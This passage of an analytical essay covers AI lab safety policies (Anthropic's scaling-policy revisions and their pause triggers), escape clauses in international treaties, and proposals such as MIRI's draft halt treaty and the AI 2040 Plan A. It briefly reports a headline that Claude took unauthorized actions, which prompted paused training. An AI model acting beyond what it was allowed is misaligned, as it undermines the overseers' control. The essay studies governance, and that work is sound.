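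The urgency that had driven the earlier work disappeared. Staff could gamble on long shots, or improve security bit by bit and hope the deadline didn't arrive. Having no acceptable alternative to success made people work harder only while they thought they could succeed. Karnofsky compares this to running a race, where he goes faster when trying to beat his personal best than when trying to set a world record.

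### Pressure on the trigger

The prospect of a pause also affected how Anthropic judged its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, which would set it back badly and, in Karnofsky's view, do little to benefit the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but working under those conditions worried him.

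When a policy fixes what a company must do once its model crosses a threshold, people who want to avoid that response have a reason to dispute whether the model has crossed it. Suppose a company would lose 100 by failing to declare a threshold that its model had crossed. Declaring the threshold also brings a loss, because the company must then do what it promised. The company loses less by declaring only if the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, multiplied by 100, is greater than the loss from the promised response. The numbers below are invented.

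| What the company must do if it declares the threshold | Cost to the company | How likely a crossing must be before it declares |
|---|---|---|
| Publish an extra report | 2 | More than 2% |
| Put stronger filters on its products | 10 | More than 10% |
| Delay training for six weeks | 30 | More than 30% |
| Pause for two years | 90 | More than 90% |
| Pause with no end in sight | 150 | It never declares |

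Nobody in this example has to lie. If the tests suggest a 40 percent chance that a model is dangerous, the company will declare that the threshold has been crossed when the response is a six-week delay, but not when it is a two-year pause. A bigger penalty for breaking the promise doesn't help, because the penalty applies only after someone has declared the threshold crossed.

Anthropic's behaviour has been consistent with this. In May 2025, it couldn't rule out that its latest model needed ASL-3 protections, so it activated them as a precaution. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It still wrote the report that crossing the threshold would have required, on the risk of models pursuing goals of their own.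 A company can publish a report or install a filter as a precaution, but it is unlikely to pause for several years on that basis.

A company's reluctance to pause has more influence on its verdict about risk when test results are ambiguous, because clear results would leave the company nearly certain either way. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials were more informative but took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished.

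One remedy is to have someone else judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, ideally someone who loses nothing if the company has to stop. Another is to make the pause cheaper. If a company's savings reduced the cost of a two-year pause from 90 to 60, it would declare the threshold crossed when the chance of a crossing passed 60 percent instead of 90 percent. The financial pledge that Anthropic dropped could therefore have made its tests more trustworthy and its pause more durable.

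An escape clause can also relieve the pressure, because it lets a company admit that a model is dangerous and carry on. The public gets an honest warning but loses the pause. Anthropic made roughly this exchange in version 3.0.

### Version 3.0 and the conditions on a pause

The new policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the industry provide a strong argument that even teams backed by leading governments couldn't use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. For its own part, it promises ambitious security research, central records of all critical development work, and systematic checks on how the models behave. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry recommendations on its own, because the developers with the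 weakest protections would then set the pace of AI development.

The company now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. If it decides that AI in general poses a high risk but goes ahead partly because its rivals' models are dangerous too, it must say what it knows about those rivals and what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve. These rules keep part of the admission in METR's escape clause.

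An appendix sets out when competitors' behaviour would require Anthropic to delay. The table is based on version 3.1. A "highly capable" model here is one that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
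| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay in the situation people usually have in mind when they worry about an AI race, where several companies are closely matched and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead nor evidence that all its competitors were safe.

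The first promise also limits how long a delay can last. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and considers a lead of less than two months insignificant. If it stops and its closest rival continues at Anthropic's previous pace, the promise stops applying after four months.

Version 3.1 adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. This makes clear that the company may pause but doesn't oblige it to.

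Anthropic has continued to revise the policy. In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, which makes it a little harder for the company to be the only judge of its own models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, retains an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic still listed it as the current version in early December.

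Some of the revisions concern the triggers. Version 3.0 set a threshold at AI that could compress two years of progress into one, which readers could take to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specifies that AI's overall abilities must improve twice as fast. If a normal year of progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in effective computing power, a year at double speed would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' output might speed up progress by much less than that, so the clarified threshold is harder to reach than the one in the looser reading. But the company can also declare the threshold met based on what it expects, without waiting to observe the change.

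*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold by itself. Karnofsky had predicted that the company would find it easier to be honest about risk once honesty no longer triggered a pause, and the filing looks like an example.

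There are other explanations, though. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and the law penalises companies that mislead investors. METR also published findings that month that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so denying this would have been awkward.

### Why Anthropic didn't wait

Anthropic could have kept the old promise until a pause was due, and only then used its escape clause. In the meantime, it might have found a way to meet the higher standards. If it hadn't, admitting this publicly might have alarmed governments into acting. Karnofsky thinks waiting wouldn't have been obviously wrong, but he had several reasons for not waiting.

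One problem with keeping the old public policy was that staff would have had two incompatible plans, an old one that nobody expected to carry out and a new one with achievable goals. To avoid confusion, managers would have had to tell everyone to ignore the public policy, which would have defeated much of the purpose of keeping it. The pressure on risk assessments would also have continued.

Karnofsky also doubted that anyone would have been alarmed. Because the evidence was ambiguous, Anthropic would have been announcing an emergency it couldn't prove. He feared that other companies would learn they could abandon a safety promise as soon as it became inconvenient, and that nobody would react. He thought a change at the last moment would look worse than one made early and on principle, and that the last moment might come soon.

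This shows a weakness in METR's clause. A required admission deters a company only if it expects people to care. If they wouldn't, the company can make the admission and carry on with few consequences.

However, the forecast depended on a political climate that soon changed. By September 2026, the heads of several leading companies were calling for slower development. If the old policy had still been in force when Anthropic declared in November that it had reached the research threshold, the company would have had to pause or explain why it wasn't pausing, shortly before joining the stock market and during a public argument about slowing down. It might well have abandoned the promise anyway, but far more people would have noticed.

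### Did Anthropic break its word?

Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might if competitors didn't make similar commitments. But he accepts that many people thought the company was binding itself to pause, and says Anthropic is responsible for giving that impression.

Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in this way. He was questioning them because he believed Anthropic had broken an earlier promise not to advance AI capabilities. He says they usually replied that the vague earlier statements didn't count, but that he should hold the company to the thresholds in its policy. By his account, when he said the company could never protect itself against state-backed hackers, they told him he didn't understand security. He considers the change a broken promise,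 but exempts Karnofsky from this criticism because he found his statements consistent. Others in the discussion said that people had chosen careers partly because of the commitment.

These accounts are compatible. The policy's text allowed the company to change anything, while employees, probably sincerely, described the policy as firm. A company in that position is trusted as though its promise were binding, until it uses its freedom to change the policy. Mowshowitz reported a general loss of trust after version 3.0, which is what we'd expect if people had relied on what employees said rather than on the text.

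Karnofsky, who began pushing to change the policy in February 2025, says it was hard and took a year. Outsiders couldn't see the resistance he met inside the company, so it did little to reassure them. The change doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much commercially, since the company completed a record-breaking stock market debut nine months later. The people who felt most betrayed were mainly those who follow AI safety closely, and they had little power to punish the company.

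Karnofsky goes further and says he doesn't believe a policy like this will get any leading AI company to slow down significantly on its own. OpenAI's partial halt over Astra in August 2026 is a small counterexample, but it lasted only weeks, and Karnofsky's claim is about significant slowdowns.

### How rivals' behaviour changes each promise

Other companies attach conditions to their safety policies too. The condition in OpenAI's 2025 framework is the narrow escape clause, which applies only after a confirmed event at a rival. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was looser. It recommended some protections for the whole industry and said that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted them too.

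| Company | What changes its obligations | What it has to establish | Its position if it knows little about its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A clear lead, or competitors that are all well protected, obliges it to delay | Clear or strong evidence about competitors | Free to continue |
| OpenAI | A rival's release of a dangerous, poorly protected model allows it to lower its safeguards | Rigorous confirmation, and a judgement that overall risk won't rise meaningfully | Still bound |
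| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other companies' failure to adopt similar protections may lead it not to adopt them | No particular standard of proof | Free to continue |

The last column matters most in practice, because companies usually know little about each other's unreleased models. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether its competitor commitments apply. Its promise to delay usually doesn't apply until it has found the evidence, whereas OpenAI remains bound by its promise when it lacks information.

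Suppose each company can learn what it needs to know about its rivals only 30 percent of the time. Then OpenAI's exception is unavailable in at least 70 percent of cases, and Anthropic is free not to delay in at least 70 percent. With better information, OpenAI could use its exception more often, and Anthropic would have to delay more often. Outside evaluators who measure every company's progress would therefore strengthen Anthropic's promise more than OpenAI's.

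Karnofsky explains why Anthropic didn't adopt the opposite rule, a promise to pause unless it had proof of what its competitors were doing. The company can rarely get such proof, so the rule could force it into a very damaging pause that nobody thought was a good idea.

Neither approach solves the problem of judging whether the trigger has been met. OpenAI's leaders already decide when a model is Critical, and they would also decide whether it was safe enough to use the escape clause, so pressure could sway two judgements instead of one.

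### The calls to slow down in 2026

In June, four months after withdrawing its promise, Anthropic said that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop AI development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and that its research institute would work on ways to make that possible. According to Quartz (2026), it wanted several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic argued that one company stopping alone would only change who was in the lead.

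The pause depended on demanding conditions. Anthropic itself said they would be hard to meet because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued while the others paused could take the lead. OpenAI took a different position that week, arguing that democratic governments should set the rules, rather than private companies acting alone.

Over the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work without waiting for an agreement, even though neither had promised a long pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that their measures included pausing some training and slowing some releases, but that "neither is stopping".

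In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a general slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies had to improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace, and that the United States seek an understanding with China. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed his call, but their support didn't oblige either company to slow down if the other steps never happened.

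Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed principles for a law, including a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. He suggested making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model for that purpose. Until there is such a law, Anthropic will wait 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The company may lengthen the wait later.

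Anthropic's wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants the law to require of everyone, which gives a rough idea of how much a company will do alone.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) dismisses the 14 days as hopelessly inadequate. Häggström had previously compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. He now thinks 85 would be more accurate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that once AI can improve itself, it will take six more generations of models to reach extreme abilities. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add a year to a year and a half, if those longer waits didn't overlap with other work.

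Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company did this to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had forced the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half its lead.

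Unlike the commitments in the policy's appendix, the delay didn't depend on evidence about competitors. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. When it announced the delay, the company also knew roughly what it would lose by waiting, whereas in 2023 it had promised a pause of unknown length at an unknown date. A short delay already under way is much easier to believe than such a promise, but rivals can learn little from it about how long the company would pause if the danger were worse.

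Observers disagree about how to read such gestures. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic sometimes makes real sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. The company's stock market debut has made its next decision harder to predict, because new shareholders may object to lost revenue. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) advises investors to find out whether the people with authority to hold back a release would keep that authority after the company missed a revenue target.

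Amodei still considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. But he also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Taken literally, this is a bigger promise than the one in the 2023 policy, because it mentions neither competitors nor an end date. But it applies only if the company's own leaders change their minds, and they would have more to lose by doing so than almost anyone else.

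## Should an AI agreement between states include a way out?

Amodei's pledge to stop if nobody can build AI safely depends on the judgement of one company's leaders. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's leading developers, but the two governments would have to decide whether either could leave. No court can force a major power to keep a treaty, so a rule against leaving wouldn't stop a determined government from doing so, but it might discourage a government that was unsure about joining.

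### What should it cost to leave?

The political economist Susanne Lohmann worked out a version of this trade-off for central banks in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). A government that sets interest rates itself is tempted to let prices rise in exchange for more jobs. People expect this and demand higher wages, so the country gets inflation without the extra jobs. Handing interest rates to a central banker who hates inflation solves that problem, but such a banker does too little in a severe recession.

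Lohmann showed that the government does better than under either arrangement if it can overrule the banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. The penalty has to be large enough to deter overruling in normal times, but small enough that overruling is worthwhile in an emergency. A banker who knows this will adjust policy in an emergency to avoid being overruled, so the government never incurs the penalty.

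In 2001, Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner applied similar reasoning to trade agreements. Governments can't predict which industries will suffer from a surge of imports and demand protection. Under a rigid agreement, a government facing enough pressure will break the rules, and its partners may retaliate until cooperation collapses. An escape clause lets it temporarily raise a tariff if it accepts a penalty, such as compensating its partners. Accepting the penalty also shows that it intends to return to the agreement. Without a penalty, governments would use the clause whenever an industry complained.

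A small example with invented numbers shows how much the size of the exit fee matters. Two countries are considering an AI pause, and each gains 20 if the other stays in it. A country that stays in loses 2 in normal conditions (60 percent likely), 10 if its industry is pressing hard to resume (30 percent), and 200 in an emergency such as a war (10 percent). Neither country knows beforehand which of these it will face. A country that leaves avoids the loss from staying but pays an exit fee.

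| Exit fee | When a country leaves | Chance it stays | Average gain from signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | Under industry pressure or in an emergency | 60% | 8.8 |
| 15 | Only in an emergency | 90% | 12.3 |
| 250 | Never | 100% | −4.2 |

With a fee of 15, a country gains 18 on average from its partner's pause. It loses an average of 4.2 by staying and 1.5 in fees, for a net gain of 12.3. The fee of 250 would keep any country that joined from leaving, but neither would join, because each would risk having to stay in the agreement during a war.

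To fit AI, the theory needs to account for actions that can't be reversed. A government can remove a tariff once an industry has recovered, and trade returns to roughly what it was. But a government that used a one-year exemption to train a far more capable model would still have the model after the exemption ended. A temporary escape clause in an AI agreement would therefore be safer if it covered only reversible actions, such as running more copies of existing models for national defence.

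### What withdrawal clauses have done

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids all but five of its members to have nuclear weapons. Under Article X, a member may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It has to give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain what the events are, but it doesn't need anyone's permission.

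The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had another way out, a first term of 25 years. The negotiators limited the term because some American allies, including Italy and West Germany, didn't want to give up nuclear weapons forever. In 1995, the treaty's members made it permanent. Almost every country has joined, and only North Korea has announced that it was leaving.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, when international inspectors wanted to look at two sites they suspected of holding nuclear waste, but suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice. The other members have never settled whether this was legal. The Security Council imposed no sanctions over the withdrawal,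 but did so after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made it easy to leave, and it didn't require a departing member to give up what it had acquired while it belonged. The Security Council tried to fix part of this in 2009 by encouraging countries that export nuclear technology to demand it back from any buyer that leaves the treaty.

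North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, but the treaty has no withdrawal clause, and the UN committee that oversees it concluded that members can't leave. North Korea later resumed sending reports to the committee. The lack of an exit kept North Korea formally a member but had no obvious effect on how it treated its citizens.

Evidence from trade suggests that countries are more likely to join agreements that allow some flexibility. In *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008), Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt compared countries with and without domestic laws against dumping, the sale of imports at unfairly low prices. These laws let a government raise tariffs under pressure without breaking world trade rules. Countries that had them were more likely to join the world trade system, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged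 lower tariffs in practice. Kucik and Reinhardt tried to correct for the possibility that countries keen on trade were also more likely to pass such laws, but no statistical correction can rule that out completely.

Withdrawals from treaties are uncommon. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals since 1945 from over 5,000 multilateral treaties. That is fewer than one for every three treaties, and many of the treaties have dozens of members. These counts don't show how many withdrawals a stricter clause would have prevented, because negotiators tend to write exits into the treaties they expect to cause trouble.

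Several countries can also leave around the same time. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all decided in 2025 to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because they feared a Russian attack. More than 160 countries remain, but most have little need for landmines. An AI agreement could fail the same way, by keeping the countries without advanced AI and losing the few that have it. In the example above, each country's troubles arose separately, but a war over Taiwan would put the United States and China in an emergency at the same time.

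The landmine treaty has an unusual withdrawal rule. Leaving takes six months, and a country that is at war when the six months end stays bound until the war is over. This prevents a government from leaving when it would most want to. Ukraine, which was already at war, responded in 2025 by declaring its obligations suspended.

### Keeping the means to resume

When North Korea left the NPT, it still had a reactor and about 8,000 spent fuel rods from which it could extract plutonium. Specialists call the means to start a forbidden activity quickly "latent capability", or "latency". Latency insures a country against an agreement's failure, because it won't have to start from nothing if its rivals cheat. It also gives those rivals less time to react if the country cheats.

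Negotiators measure the danger as breakout time, which is how long a country would need to make enough material for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was meant to lengthen that from two or three months to at least a year. Iran kept some of its centrifuges, which left it some insurance, and other governments gained nine or ten more months to respond. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the limits. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, although Iran had not built a weapon and still belonged to the NPT.

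By some measures, Japan is much better placed to build a nuclear weapon, with an advanced nuclear industry and tonnes of separated plutonium, yet nobody threatens to bomb it. It accepts close inspection, is allied with the United States, and hasn't shown signs of wanting a weapon.

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann uses statistics and case histories in *Influence without Arms* (2024) to show that nuclear latency helps countries deter attacks and gain influence, but can also provoke conflict and arms races. The statistics are hard to interpret because countries in dangerous regions have more reason to seek latency. Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) explains that a middling amount may give a country the most bargaining power, because the country needs enough latency to credibly threaten to build a bomb, but not so much that other countries doubt its promise not to build one.

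The second problem Volpe describes is worse for AI. A uranium plant uses specialised equipment, but the chips that train a new model also run existing ones, and few governments would shut down the data centres their economies rely on.

### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants a global halt to AI development, published a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing, possibly for decades. Existing models could keep running.

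The draft limits training by the number of floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. Members would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations. They would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and would not restrict smaller ones. These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times as much computing as the ban would allow.

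To check compliance, members would first have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest using sales records, electricity consumption, informers, surprise inspections and intelligence agencies. Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to the large sites until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that report what each chip is doing. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, because those would make a training run of a given size more dangerous.

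The inspectors couldn't leave because a large data centre could pass the limit too quickly. Suppose each chip manages 10^15 useful operations a second. Sixteen chips would need about two years to reach the 10^24 limit, but a data centre with 100,000 chips would need less than three hours. A run a thousand times larger, which is closer to what a serious attempt to get ahead might involve, would take that data centre about four months. That is the AI equivalent of breakout time, and it shrinks as chips and algorithms improve.

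The coalition would also need to restrain countries that refused to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They would offer reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and use economic sanctions if that failed. The full draft treaty also allows members to disable a country's AI infrastructure as a last resort.

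The full draft does contain a withdrawal article, which borrows the NPT's "extraordinary events" wording but requires a departing member to hand over or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves. This requirement deals with the weakness that North Korea exploited, but it also creates a heavy penalty for leaving. A government whose hospitals, banks and army depended on those chips would find the penalty closer to the 250 in the example than to the 15, and might not sign. If it signed and later wanted to leave, it would probably keep the chips and dare the others to act.

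Some people who would rather slow AI down than halt it complain that the draft has no exit plan, by which they mean an explanation of how the halt would end for everybody, not an article letting one state withdraw. Its defenders reply that a council led by the United States and China could relax the limits once researchers had made a convincing case that doing so was safe, and that people at that time will be better placed to judge than anyone writing a treaty now. The limits are adjustable, but the critics also point out that a halt would slow much of the safety research needed to make that case, since researchers could study only today's models.

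The reply seems to get the details right but underestimate the political difficulty. A government that can't tell whether it is committing for five years or fifty will assume fifty when it weighs what it would give up. The NPT's negotiators addressed that worry with a fixed first term, and negotiators of an AI halt could do the same by requiring a vote to renew it after, say, ten years.

### Planning for the deal to break

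AI 2040: Plan A, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is both a scenario and a policy recommendation. In the scenario, the United States and China pause training in 2029, set up inspections, and then resume at a pace both accept. They stop again in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts, and allow superintelligence only in 2040. The project's members don't expect governments to do this. They put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent in an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

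Fear that the deal will break down shapes the scenario's whole timetable. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the biggest danger of going too slowly is that the deal collapses first. He cites the short-lived Iran deal and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026.

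Eli Lifland, one of Plan A's six authors, estimates a roughly 35 to 40 percent chance that such a deal dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years, with the two outcomes about equally likely. If the risk stayed the same for the next five years, the ten-year total would be about 60 percent. Lifland expects the later risk to be lower because better AI would supply technology that makes the deal more stable. These are guesses, and the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* recommends that other researchers study more seriously how often past agreements declined.

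Plan A would let AI companies add a lot of computing power during the agreement, so if it broke down, both countries could race much faster than before. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, told Rodriguez and Cox that the remedy is to destroy the data centres built after the deal, which would return everyone to roughly where they began.

Under a method called mutually assured compute destruction, the United States would put nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of the Chinese army, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, describes what should happen if the agreement collapses: the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy them first. Each country would keep older chips in storage at home,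 in proportion to what it had before the agreement.

This amounts to an exit penalty that grows with the power of the technology, because a country that leaves loses whatever it has built since joining. Patell and Guest worried that any fixed penalty would come to look trivial as AI improved. A penalty measured in computing power avoids that problem if someone enforces it.

### Would anyone collect?

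In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates how quickly AI could improve itself if someone broke Plan A, a proposed agreement between states. Under the plan, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI improves itself about five times as fast with ten times as much computing power. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (5 × 5 = 25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040. Anyone who broke the agreement could also immediately start using algorithms that companies had published but the agreement had banned.

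Davidson sees three obstacles to destroying the chips in time. Inspectors would have to detect cheating within days or hours. The other side would then have to destroy data centres that the cheat had prepared to defend. Its leaders would also have to want to destroy them, which would be the hardest condition to meet.

Suppose the United States cheats in 2040, when it has 35 percent of the world's computing power and China has 20 percent. If both sides carry out the destruction and fall back on stored chips, the United States would have 80 percent and China 8 percent, so China would drop from more than half of the American total to a tenth. China would also lose most of its new factories and robots, which the plan exposes to attack so that nobody can rebuild quickly. A Chinese leader who cared mainly about not falling behind would do better to race. The threat of destruction is credible only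 if both governments still believe, perhaps after several changes of leader, that a fast race would probably end with AI out of control.

Nuclear deterrence is a poor guide here. It works because fear of retaliation stops each side from striking, but under Plan A that fear would keep each side from punishing a violation.

Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without human approval. This is an extreme version of Schelling's burned bridge, and a false alarm could wreck two economies. Friedman warns in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that in a crisis, each government might seize or sabotage the other's property before it lost its own. Countries can hide nuclear missiles on submarines, so they don't need to fire first, but they can't hide a data centre in Mongolia.

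Another critic objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators approve, American regulators are frightened, and the two presidents shout at each other until Xi gives way. The critic points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would argue about whether a training method was dangerous. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, that they would welcome a better procedure, and that improvising with open research and a deterrent is still better than having neither.

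That is a fair defence against the status quo, but Plan A has a huge penalty for a complete breakdown and none for a small dispute. The theory of escape clauses can help to fill this gap. Trade agreements last partly because a government can break one rule, accept a penalty and stay in. For instance, a country that approved a disputed training method could lose a tenth of its chips for a year while arbitrators heard the case. Partners would also be far more willing to impose a penalty of that size.

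Davidson would rather start by limiting chips and let software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that went badly, but nobody would want to scrap a hundredfold increase in chips once they had it. His main reservation is that gains from extra computing power are probably easier to make safe than gains from new kinds of software. The AI Futures Project thinks a version of its plan that limits chips deserves study and might be easier to enforce.

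Whether the extra chips are worth the danger depends on how bad the alternative is thought to be. Someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 60 percent without any deal, 10 percent if Plan A holds, and 80 percent if it breaks down and the destruction fails. With a 40 percent chance of such a breakdown, the overall risk under Plan A is 38 percent, so the deal is well worth trying. A more optimistic person might put the same three risks at 10, 2 and 40 percent. With the same chance of a breakdown, Plan A then raises the overall risk from 10 to about 17 percent. A breakdown might also be less dangerous than in these examples, because researchers would have had several extra years to learn how to control AI.

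A more basic problem is whether voters would accept such an agreement. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a reader who couldn't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, placed in Canada because it is easy for the United States to attack. Mowshowitz thinks they would if the money was good enough. The same survey of reactions includes Nate Soares, MIRI's president, who doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks that trying it might produce evidence alarming enough to make governments switch to a full halt. An agreement should also allow for that switch, since governments may learn that the pace they accepted was too fast.

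### Promising restraint without a treaty

If no treaty exists, or one has just collapsed, other countries have to guess what the leading country in AI will do with its advantage. Patell and Guest propose that the United States pledge restraint to reassure them, since a rival that feared for its survival might attack before the United States had AI powerful enough to threaten it.

A public vow alone would do little to bind a country. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it. Other governments usually punish broken promises by refusing to cooperate next time, but a country with overwhelming power might not need their cooperation again.

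Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten a rival's survival even if it later wanted to. They discuss hardware that keeps AI systems from having certain capabilities, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how models should behave. Hardware limits are harder to reverse, since a government can rewrite a document as easily as a company can revise its safety policy.

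They concede that if everyone were certain the United States was about to gain overwhelming power, credible restraint would be very hard to achieve. Real rivals are less certain, which makes it easier. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40 percent chance that AI can give one country such power, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 percent chance that it would then use it against the rival. The combined danger is 10 percent. If the rival would risk a war to avoid any danger above 8 percent, measures that cut the chance of use against it to 30 percent would be enough, because they would lower the combined danger to 6 percent. The measures also have to last only until the rival catches up or finds some other protection.

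Two countries negotiating an AI treaty could plan for its failure by taking steps, before signing, that limit what each could do to the other after a breakdown. Each would then have less reason to strike first if the treaty seemed likely to fail, and the steps wouldn't make leaving more attractive.

The United States and China are a long way from negotiating any of this. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, that agreement wasn't in any written statement released after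 the talks. Neither side has announced a limit on training or an inspection of the other's data centres.

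## Should advocates of a global AI pause plan for not getting one?

As long as governments aren't negotiating limits on training, people who want a global AI pause have to decide how much to prepare for a world that doesn't pause. On 31 October 2026, in an essay called *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander argued that many of them were throwing away their best chance of surviving such a world. "SURA" stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Alexander's definition, which Mowshowitz quotes, contains three demands:

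- Companies that take the danger seriously should stop, even if they expect their rivals to carry on.
- Employees who take it seriously should resign, even if they work on safety and think their employer is better than its competitors.
- Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whatever other countries do.

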